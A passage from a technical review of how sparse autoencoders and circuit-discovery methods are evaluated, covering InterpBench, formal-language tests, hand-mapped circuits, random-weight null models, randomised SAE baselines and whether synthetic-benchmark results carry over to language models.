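ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had shown no clear difference. The refined version of edge attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods are equally good, but with 16 networks the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

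The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because training continued until the networks scored perfectly on every swap test. Small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, while ACDC uses interventions much like those used to train the networks. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these small networks won't be faithful on large ones, but that doesn't follow if the failure comes from tiny gradients, which a normally trained network may not have.

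InterpBench does not test SAEs. Each of its networks performs only one task, so it has too few features for a meaningful trial. The training also assigns variables to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the experimenter knows which part carries a variable but not which direction represents it. An experimenter could still test whether swapping a few SAE latents has the same effect as swapping the variable in the program. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning variables to subspaces and training each network on many circuits. A follow-up project in 2024 trained networks in which several known circuits share one MLP, and proposed testing SAEs as one of the next steps.

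### Grammars as a source of labels

Formal languages provide a less controlled test. Researchers write the grammar and let the network learn it through ordinary training, so they know which variables the task involves but not how the network handles them. This is similar to testing on board games, except that some grammars leave few plausible ways to produce correct output.

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, 2024) trained small transformers on three formal languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. More than 99 per cent of the strings the transformers generated were valid. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the 128-dimensional output of the first of the transformer's two blocks.

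The arithmetic language writes each operator before its operands, so a generator has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator with one operand leaves it unchanged, one with two raises it by 1, one with three raises it by 2, and a digit lowers it by 1. The expression is complete when the count reaches 0. One SAE had a latent that was active exactly when the count was 1. For brackets, Menon and colleagues found latents that were active only above a certain nesting depth, and for English they found a latent for each part of speech.

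These latents came from TopK SAEs. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable ones. The choice of normalisation, meaning how the SAE rescales its data, mattered as much. The table gives the share of valid strings the network generated when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity settings:

| Language | L1, best of four normalisation settings | TopK, no normalisation | TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised |
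|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.01% | 49% | 0.06% |
| Arithmetic | 33% | 99.9% | 0% |
| English | 1.1% | 92% | 0.4% |

The averages include poor sparsity settings, so the best individual L1 SAEs may have done much better than the table shows. But the differences are so large that a single training choice could easily cause an SAE to fail on one of these networks.

Menon and colleagues then tested whether their networks used the latents. They gave the arithmetic network unfinished expressions and fixed the "one expression missing" latent at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. If the latent controlled the count, the network should have stopped too early or continued too long. It generated the right number of expressions in every example they report, and these needed 1, 2, 4 and 8 more. Fixing the adjective latent in the English network also had essentially no effect on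 the parts of speech the network produced or on its grammar.

The network may still keep a count. The SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations in this test, so everything the second block received had passed through the latents. Either other latents also carried the count, or the second block recomputed it from the preceding symbols. In both cases, the latent accurately detects a variable that the task requires, but it isn't what controls the network's output.

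The researchers added a causal loss to SAE training to find latents that do have an effect. This loss takes two tokens from the same string with similar latent activity, mixes their latents in a random proportion, and requires the network's output to be the same mixture of its two original outputs. With it, the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had predictable effects. For example, strengthening the adjective latent produced more nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar. Large changes also made many sentences ungrammatical.

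However, the causal loss favours features with a roughly linear effect on the output. The grammar has a fixed rule for what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, which the network has to determine from earlier words. The SAEs trained with this loss learned no latents for nouns, or for the counts in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues acknowledge this bias and present the method only as a proof of concept.

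*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) later compared several SAE designs on the same English grammar. The parts of speech formed separate clusters in the network's activations, but in every design except SpaDE, some latents for different parts of speech were active together. This fits the paper's argument that each design makes its own assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The comparison measured how well latents match parts of speech, which doesn't by itself show whether the network uses them.

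### A circuit mapped by hand

A language model can serve as a partial test system if researchers have already worked out how it performs one task. In GPT-2 Small, the best-studied example is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model has to identify John as the repeated name and predict "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit in which some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and others use that information to ignore it and copy the remaining name.

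Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this knowledge to build a reference dictionary. They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. With these labels, they computed a supervised dictionary whose features correspond to the values of the attributes. They then applied three tests to this dictionary and to SAEs:

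1. Does the model still perform the task when reconstructions replace its activations, and does it fail when only the part that the dictionary can't reconstruct remains?
2. Can one change an attribute, such as the name to be predicted, by removing a few features and adding a few others?
3. Do individual features correspond to attributes, as measured by F1, and do they have the effects one would expect?

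The second test doesn't require a latent to match any attribute, so a dictionary that divides the information in an unfamiliar way can still pass. For each sentence, the experimenter searches for the latents whose replacement comes closest to producing the desired change, then compares the result with replacing the whole activation vector. The number and size of the changes to the latents also matter, since replacing nearly everything would prove nothing.

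The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, which is good evidence that the three attributes capture what the model uses for this task. It is still an approximate standard of comparison, because researchers inferred the circuit from experiments and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, circuits found by hand are never completely faithful to the model.

The SAEs also contained interpretable features for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on general web text. Makelov and colleagues identified two faults in the task-specific SAEs and reproduced both in small artificial models. In feature occlusion, an SAE learns only the stronger of two attributes, even when the difference is slight and the model uses both. In over-splitting, an SAE divides a two-way distinction,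 such as which name comes first, among many latents with no clear meaning.

The shortfall in control depended on the type of SAE. The 2025 conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports that Gated and TopK SAEs are competitive with the supervised features. This is among the more encouraging results for SAEs on a real language model, though it covers one narrow task with three attributes.

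### When the builders misunderstood their own network

All these tests assume that the experimenter is right about the system, and one prominent toy model shows how that assumption can fail. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) proposed a method that breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. The method looks for weight components, each meant to be one mechanism of the network, that together give the shortest description of what the network does on each input. Roughly, each input should need only a few simple components.

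To test the method on a network with more mechanisms than neurons, they trained one to calculate the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Since each neuron applies one ReLU, an obvious solution is to calculate 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution. It therefore seemed to perform computation in superposition, in which a network calculates more non-linear functions than it has neurons by relying on few inputs being active at once.

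In June 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* offered another explanation. The network's noisy residual stream makes the inputs leak into one another, and the paper showed that this effectively changes the task. Besides computing the 100 ReLU functions, the neurons have to produce a fixed linear mixture of the inputs, described by an unintended matrix.

The researchers separated the two parts of the task and varied the size of the mixing matrix. The network's advantage over the 50-function solution grew with the size of the matrix and disappeared when the matrix was removed. The neurons' directions also lay mainly in the subspace associated with the matrix's 50 largest eigenvalues, as expected if the neurons were mostly handling the mixture. The researchers haven't fully explained the network, which is why the title includes "probably". But if they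 are right, a decomposition into 100 components, one for each ReLU function, would misdescribe the network even though it matched what the builders intended.

The low error showed only that the network did better than one particular alternative, although it had seemed to confirm the intended algorithm. Removing the mixing matrix was a much more direct test. InterpBench's swap tests serve a similar purpose, because they check the internal steps as well as the output.

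Researchers have since looked for toy networks that do compute in superposition. A later analysis argues that a version of the same network probably does so when trained with a different loss. Researchers also hand-built a network to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, and found that a trained network only partly used the same mechanism. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to report whether both inputs in each pair are active, which means 45 answers for 10 inputs. Theoretical designs already existed for doing this with few neurons, but there was little evidence on whether training would produce them. The trained networks used dense circuits, in which many neurons contribute to each answer. A method that looks for a small, separate mechanism behind each answer may therefore find none, even though the experimenter knows which 45 functions the network was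 trained to calculate.

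## What should a method find in an untrained network?

Every test system so far contains something that a method ought to find. The usual null model for SAEs is a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. SAEs trained on such networks still have latents that another language model can describe about as well as those from a trained network.

### The logic of a null model

The best-known use of null models comes from image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map of a bird photograph looked good if it highlighted the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produces strikingly similar pictures. They proposed two tests:

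- Replace the network's weights with random ones, either from the top layer down or one layer at a time, and compare the new map with the original.
- Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

A map that barely changes can't show what the network has learned. The plain gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed, and its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

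For methods that multiply the gradient by the input, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the map almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the structure of the input dominates the product. With a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are 0, so their product with the gradient is 0 whatever the weights are. The image therefore gives every network's map the shape of the digit.

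In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a similar check to SAEs. They extracted features from a one-layer transformer and used a transformer with random weights as a control. The random network processes the same text, so the control can reveal latents that merely reflect the text. But a single layer is close to the input, and the control did not show what would happen in deeper networks.

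### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, made this comparison for Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- The trained version is the ordinary model.
- The re-randomised version replaces every weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
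- The version with trained embeddings does the same but keeps the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions.
- The step-0 version has the weights the model started with before training.
- The noise control keeps all the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurs. The network therefore receives no information about which words the text contains.

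They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 262,144 for the largest model, and 32 latents were active on each token. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each. Llama then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

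At every model size, the random versions scored close to the trained one, while the noise control stayed near chance. The paper plots most of these results, but an appendix lists scores for 16 latents from each version of the largest model. These scores average 0.85 for the trained version, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions, 0.84 for step-0 and 0.49 for the noise control. With so few latents, the small differences among the first four averages mean little.

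Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The scores also rose in random networks, so the increase isn't evidence that larger models learn clearer features.

Reconstruction showed a similar pattern. The random versions were much closer to the trained version than to the noise control, which often had far lower explained variance. The re-randomised versions resembled the trained version more than the step-0 version did, perhaps because they preserve the scale of the trained weights. Loss recovered is not a useful measure here because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

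The results held when the researchers used ten times as much training data for two of the models and when they varied the dictionary size for another. They also trained a deliberately poor SAE on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar auto-interpretability scores. The score therefore barely depends on the SAE's quality, let alone on whether the network has learned anything.

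### Latents for single tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents in random networks were simpler. To test this, they took the passages that activated each latent most strongly and added up its activation separately for each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token's share, p₁, p₂ and so on, from which they calculated the entropy:

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A latent's entropy is 0 if the latent is active on only one token, and it increases as the activation spreads more evenly over different tokens.

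For each version of the largest model, the table gives averages for the 16 published latents, divided into earlier and later layers. Each average covers only eight latents.

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
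| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises with depth in the trained network but stays low in the random networks. For example, one latent in layer 24 of the re-randomised network has a score of 0.96 and is active only on the word "vegetables". A latent in layer 16 of the trained network has almost the same score, but it responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in street addresses, and has an entropy of 0.41.

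The noise control also has high-entropy latents, which are active on many tokens without any pattern, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The trained network differs in having some latents with both high entropy and a high score. In the random networks, scores tend to fall as entropy rises, so latents that respond to many tokens are usually hard to describe.

The trained network's scores also fall in the later layers, where its latents respond to more complex patterns. A trained network can therefore score lower than an untrained one partly because it has learned more, and averaging the scores over all latents hides this.

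A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible description. One latent in the re-randomised network is active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez", but its description is "Polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.95. The appendix shows only five passages for each latent, so the description may fit others better, but it doesn't match the pattern in these five.

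Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure and don't claim it measures abstractness directly. A latent that responds to two unrelated tokens has higher entropy than one that responds to a single token, but it isn't more abstract. For instance, one latent in the re-randomised network responds to both "audio" and "laid".

### What random weights preserve

Random weights remove everything the network learned about grammar, facts and meaning, but they leave a good deal of structure in the activations.

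Most importantly, untrained networks preserve the identity of each token. Even a random embedding gives "vegetables" the same vector every time it occurs. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is already there, so this vector is still present in the last layer.

An untrained network's activations still preserve the statistics of the text. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and only one of them occupies each position, so token identity is an extremely sparse set of features. SAEs are designed to find sparse features, and the largest have about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, so it would be surprising if they did not find tokens. The architecture also passes information between positions, so the activations at one token contain traces of earlier ones.

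The noise control is evidence that token identity matters. It keeps the trained weights but not the consistent token vectors, and its scores fall to chance. The re-randomised version keeps consistent token vectors but not the trained weights, and its scores stay high. Trained embeddings, which might give related words similar vectors, make no clear difference. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network can't process noise as it would text, but a description of a latent in words can only succeed if the activations contain information about words.

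Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse structure in random networks. Either the input text is already in superposition and the network preserves it, or the network creates or strengthens the superposition.

A short calculation supports the first. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z contains the strengths of the few active features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions change. A ReLU breaks this exact relationship, but the researchers found that the structure survived in a small example. They placed three sparse features in two dimensions, where the data points form arms along the feature directions, and passed the points through a random two-layer network. The outputs still had arms, with fewer points between them than before.

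To compare the explanations on a larger scale, they used Conjecture's recipe for artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. They no longer knew the true directions after the data had passed through a random two-layer network, so they measured how sparse an SAE's latents could be at a given explained variance. For comparison, they used random noise with the same mean and spread.

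Before passing through the random network, the artificial data could be described much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small, and both outputs were fairly sparse. This favours the second explanation, since the random network seems to produce sparsity almost regardless of its input. The researchers then tested word vectors from GloVe, an earlier method. These could also be described more sparsely than noise, though by a smaller margin than the artificial data, and a random network again made both sparser. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

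However, sparsity and interpretability may have different causes. A random network might produce sparse outputs from pure noise. This would help an SAE reconstruct them, but its latents would be unrelated to the text. The second explanation could therefore account for good reconstruction but not for good descriptions, which require information from the input.

SAEs can be defended on the grounds that even a random network performs a simple computation, carrying tokens forward and mixing them. A latent for "vegetables" may describe part of that computation correctly. If so, the error is in taking a high auto-interpretability score as evidence of learned features, not in the SAE's output. Heap and colleagues largely accept this in their revised version. They claim only that average scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

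The reply is plausible, but an easily described latent isn't necessarily correct. Researchers could check a latent directly in an untrained network, because the embeddings are known. At the input, the latent for "vegetables" should point along that token's embedding, once researchers subtract any average shared by all tokens. A correct method should therefore find token features in an untrained network, so it is more useful to ask which features appear only after training.

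Based on Adebayo and colleagues' second test, another possible null model is a language model trained on text with its words in random order. It would learn which words are common but nothing about grammar. Latents that appeared in an ordinary model but not in this one would be better evidence that the ordinary model had learned about sentences than latents missing from a network with random weights.

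### Why random game networks fail

Results from board games seem to contradict these findings. The best SAE on Karvonen and colleagues' trained chess network had a board reconstruction score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results differ because language is sparser than the games.

The difference between the metrics is probably more important. Auto-interpretability gives credit for any pattern that a language model can describe, including a single token. Board reconstruction gives credit only for facts on a fixed list, most of which depend on the whole sequence of moves. In the chess test, the current token's identity is also useless because it is always a full stop.

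Reconstruction scores within the random chess network support this explanation. They were high for whether the player has a queen but zero for whether an en passant capture is available. The network and the sparsity of its input were the same in both cases. Only the property differed, which changed how useful surface cues such as text length were.

Swapping the metrics between chess and language would test this explanation. If it is right, a random chess network should have many latents that are easy to describe, such as one for the letter "N" that marks a knight's move. A random language network should do badly on a fact that requires tracking earlier text, such as whether a bracket is still open. Sparsity may still contribute, because a chess or Othello record uses far fewer distinct tokens than ordinary text.

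### Randomising the autoencoder

Researchers can randomise part of the SAE instead of the network, to test whether a good score depends on what the SAE has learned. An early forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared dictionary learning with several other ways of choosing directions in Pythia-70M. The learned features had better auto-interpretability scores than every baseline.

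Korznikov and colleagues, who had also found that SAEs could reconstruct artificial data well while missing most of its features, used more demanding baselines. Each fixes part of the SAE at random values but trains the rest:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. If a training step takes it further away, the program moves it back.
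- The frozen encoder keeps the random directions that determine which inputs activate each latent. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trainable.

They trained these SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
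|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures) for the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs on the usual metrics, so good scores on them don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

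No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The paper's main comparison uses the frozen decoder for sparse probing (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAE) and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The frozen decoder does badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder is clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents.

The scores also start well above zero. Guessing gives 0.5 in sparse probing, so the frozen encoder achieves about 64 per cent of the trained SAE's margin over chance, although its raw score is 89 per cent of the trained SAE's. The causal editing score averages whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test completely and passes the second almost completely, so it scores about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and still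 scored 0.485.

On layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen decoder therefore has only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. On the other two layers, the baselines come close to the trained SAEs mainly because none of the SAEs edits well; even the trained ones scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

Across all three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with baselines. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

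### How random is a frozen decoder?

The baselines also differ in whether their randomness affects what the metric measures. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder has random directions, but its encoder is still trained on 500 million tokens. A good interpretability or probing score for this baseline therefore doesn't show that the metric gives random features high scores.

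The frozen encoder is a better test of these metrics. Its auto-interpretability scores were much lower than the trained SAE's. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. This metric therefore distinguishes learned from random activity on a trained network. Sparse probing distinguishes them less clearly. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance.

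For causal editing, the decoder's directions matter, and the best baseline is the soft-frozen decoder. Its name suggests that the directions are nearly random, but a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts at a right angle to a feature. If r is its starting direction and d is the feature's direction, training can move it to

0.8r + 0.6d

This vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to the feature has a similarity of about 0.10. If that closest latent turns 37 degrees towards the feature, its similarity rises to about 0.68.

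Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a feature's exact direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That is correct for the exact direction, but a latent at 0.68 is still far closer to the feature than a random direction would be, even though it would fail the usual 0.8 cut-off for recovery. Editing with such a latent adds a substantial amount of the feature, and the rest of the change is in a random direction that may have little effect on the model.

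The researchers also tried stricter limits. In the next table, the similarity that a latent could reach is estimated with the method above and doesn't come from the paper. The first row shows the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random. In the previous table, its random directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they already contained some information about the model.

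| Minimum similarity to start | Largest turn | Similarity a latent could reach | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (trained) | any | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

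Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, although explained variance falls. They take this as further evidence that these two metrics don't measure feature learning. For editing, the comparison with the fully frozen decoder suggests another reading, that a small amount of learning accounts for most of the trained SAE's advantage. Allowing the directions to turn by up to 18 degrees raises the score from 0.56 to 0.68, about three quarters of the way to the trained SAE's score.

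Both readings imply that causal editing is a coarse measure. It detects whether the decoder has learned something about the model, but it can't distinguish directions that partly match the features from those that match them closely. The limit hardly changes sparse probing scores, as expected for a metric that uses only the latents' activity.

The soft-frozen baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. In a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their starting points. After 10 per cent, the typical cosine similarity to the start was about 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be "lazy", reducing the loss through small adjustments to random directions without discovering new ones. Their measurements show that reconstruction becomes good early, but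 a similarity of 0.8 means a turn of about 37 degrees, which is not a small adjustment in so many dimensions, and the directions may continue to change during the remaining 90 per cent of training.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap separately for each metric. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Reporting each metric's value for an SAE that does nothing would make the gaps easier to interpret, since a difference of 0.02 means little on a layer where the trained SAE is only 0.02 above that value.

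## Do results on artificial data carry over to language models?

Artificial data is the only test system with a complete list of true features, but researchers want to understand language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso connect the two with the lower-bound argument mentioned in the introduction, that an SAE which fails on features that are linear by construction should also fail on a language model.

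### The lower-bound argument

The argument has three premises:

1. SAEs fail to recover all the features in the artificial data.
2. A language model's activations are at least as hard to take apart, because they contain the same complications and perhaps others, such as features that aren't directions.
3. A method that fails on an easier problem will also fail on a harder one of the same kind.

The first premise is a measurement. Researchers disagree about which design does best, but no ordinary SAE has recovered everything on the benchmark.

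A failure on artificial data plausibly carries over to language models if its cause also exists there. Absorption, for example, occurs when one feature implies another, and language has many such pairs. But some failures depend on the settings of the artificial data. The chance alignments that Matching Pursuit exploits shrink as the number of dimensions grows, and many language models have more dimensions than the benchmark.

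The second premise is the most doubtful. The artificial data is a best case only in that it is linear. Its creators deliberately made it hard in other ways, as *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* acknowledges.

### Is the artificial case easier?

One way to compare difficulty is to measure how much the feature directions overlap. In the benchmark, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso liken to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Wider models can hold far more features at the same overlap. In 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity below 0.1. By this measure, the benchmark is harder than a large modern language model.

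However, the number of features active at once matters more for telling them apart, and the overlap between neighbours doesn't depend on that number. By the rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the benchmark's 768 dimensions are more than enough to find its active features. Suppose that Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, represents a billion features and that 200 are active at a time. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents for this model begin to mix at an L0 of about 200.) The same rule then requires about 6,200 dimensions, nearly three times as many as the model has. In 2,304 dimensions, the rule would allow only about 70 of the billion features to be active at once.

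This calculation isn't in the paper, and it assumes random directions and equally common features. A trained network can do better than random by giving similar directions to features that rarely occur together, as small networks do. It also has to use its features, which limits how much interference there can be. But the calculation shows that two systems with about the same overlap can differ greatly in difficulty.

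The benchmark's SAEs also have only one latent for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this shortage by arguing that SAEs for language models always have too few latents as well. This is a good reason to test narrow SAEs, but it doesn't show that one in four is a realistic ratio. If a model had a billion features, an SAE with a million latents would have one for every thousand. The amount of hedging also depends on how often the missing features are active and how closely they are tied to the others, and nobody knows either for a language model. A shortage of latents can't explain every failure, because Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs a latent for every feature, and three of their four designs still missed almost all the features.

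In other ways the benchmark is easier than language. Its rarest features are active on one input in 2,000, so each appears about 100,000 times during an SAE's training. A language model presumably has features for names and facts that occur once in many millions of words. The correlations between the artificial features are also weak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that nobody knows how many features to include, or how correlated and hierarchical to make them, and that real networks may have complications no one has thought to include.

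Artificial data is easier for an SAE in some ways and harder in others, so a failure on it doesn't by itself show that SAEs will fail on language models. The inference is stronger if researchers know why the SAE failed and the same cause exists in language models.

### Known findings and new predictions

As evidence that their data is realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to five findings from language models that also appear on the benchmark:

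- Matryoshka SAEs score well on measures of latent quality but reconstruct poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- Supervised probes detect features better than SAE latents do.
- Raising the L0 improves recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

Researchers knew all five findings before the benchmark existed, so it didn't predict them. The paper doesn't report adjusting the data until the findings appeared, and it says the settings were meant to be challenging but tractable. But the benchmark includes hierarchy and correlation because SAEs were already known to struggle with them. JumpReLU was also tuned for artificial data, which may have helped it match BatchTopK.

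The third and fourth findings would probably appear on almost any data, since labels help a detector and extra active latents produce both more hits and more false alarms. The first two are more informative because one design scores best on quality and another on reconstruction, and this held when the researchers changed the features' frequencies, correlations and hierarchy. But the Matryoshka SAE came last when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same benchmark, so the first finding also depends on how researchers train and score the SAEs.

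Predictions made in advance would be better evidence that results carry over, but their record is mixed. The work on hedging had a modest success. Experiments on small artificial datasets suggested reweighting the Matryoshka SAE, and the reweighted version also did better on Gemma-2-2B.

The improvements that Claude found on the large benchmark have carried over less well to language models. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that the most novel change, the correction to the encoder's first estimate, "seems to break on LLMs" at the strength that worked best on artificial data. At lower strengths, the author couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. He thinks another change, sorting the latents by frequency, is almost certainly an improvement, but he hasn't proved it.

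These results don't rule out that the improvements transfer, because the scores for language models are unreliable. Different *SAEBench* scores often moved in opposite directions. The author estimates that properly testing one change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

### Testing the metrics on artificial data

Chanin used the benchmark to find out which *SAEBench* scores deserve trust, by comparing them with the true recovery of the 35 SAEs mentioned earlier. He built the artificial versions of the three metrics as follows:

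- For sparse probing, 92 tasks ask whether a feature, or a combination of two or three features, is active. The combinations represent human concepts that don't match one feature, such as a letter that the network represents separately as a capital and in lower case.
- For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the related concepts are four sibling features from one tree, and there are 60 such groups.
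- For spurious correlation removal (SCR), there are 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees. The probe acquires its bias by learning the first feature from examples in which the second, unwanted one always accompanies it.

Some tasks involve only features outside the 4,096 most common. These tasks serve as a negative control because the SAEs should have no latents for those features, so scores on them shouldn't rise with the quality of the SAE.

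The table gives rank correlations between each score and the two measures of true recovery across the 35 trained SAEs. With 35 SAEs, a score unrelated to recovery would often show a correlation of up to about 0.33 in either direction by chance.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
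| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Sparse probing, single features outside the SAE | 16 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, features outside the SAE | 10 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure of recovery. Sparse probing tracks the MCC better than it tracks F1, although it uses only the latents' activity and the MCC uses only their directions. His explanation is that a probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so latents that fire too often barely lower the probing score. Such latents don't lower the MCC either, but they do lower F1.

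The strong negative correlation between TPP and F1 may partly reflect the choice of SAEs. F1 falls as L0 rises in four of the five designs, so any score that rises with L0 would show a negative correlation with F1.

Chanin also tested whether the metrics can detect a broken SAE. He made two degraded versions of a published Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. One has the original encoder but shuffled decoder directions, so each latent writes another latent's direction. The other has random weights, with its threshold set to give the same L0.

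| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
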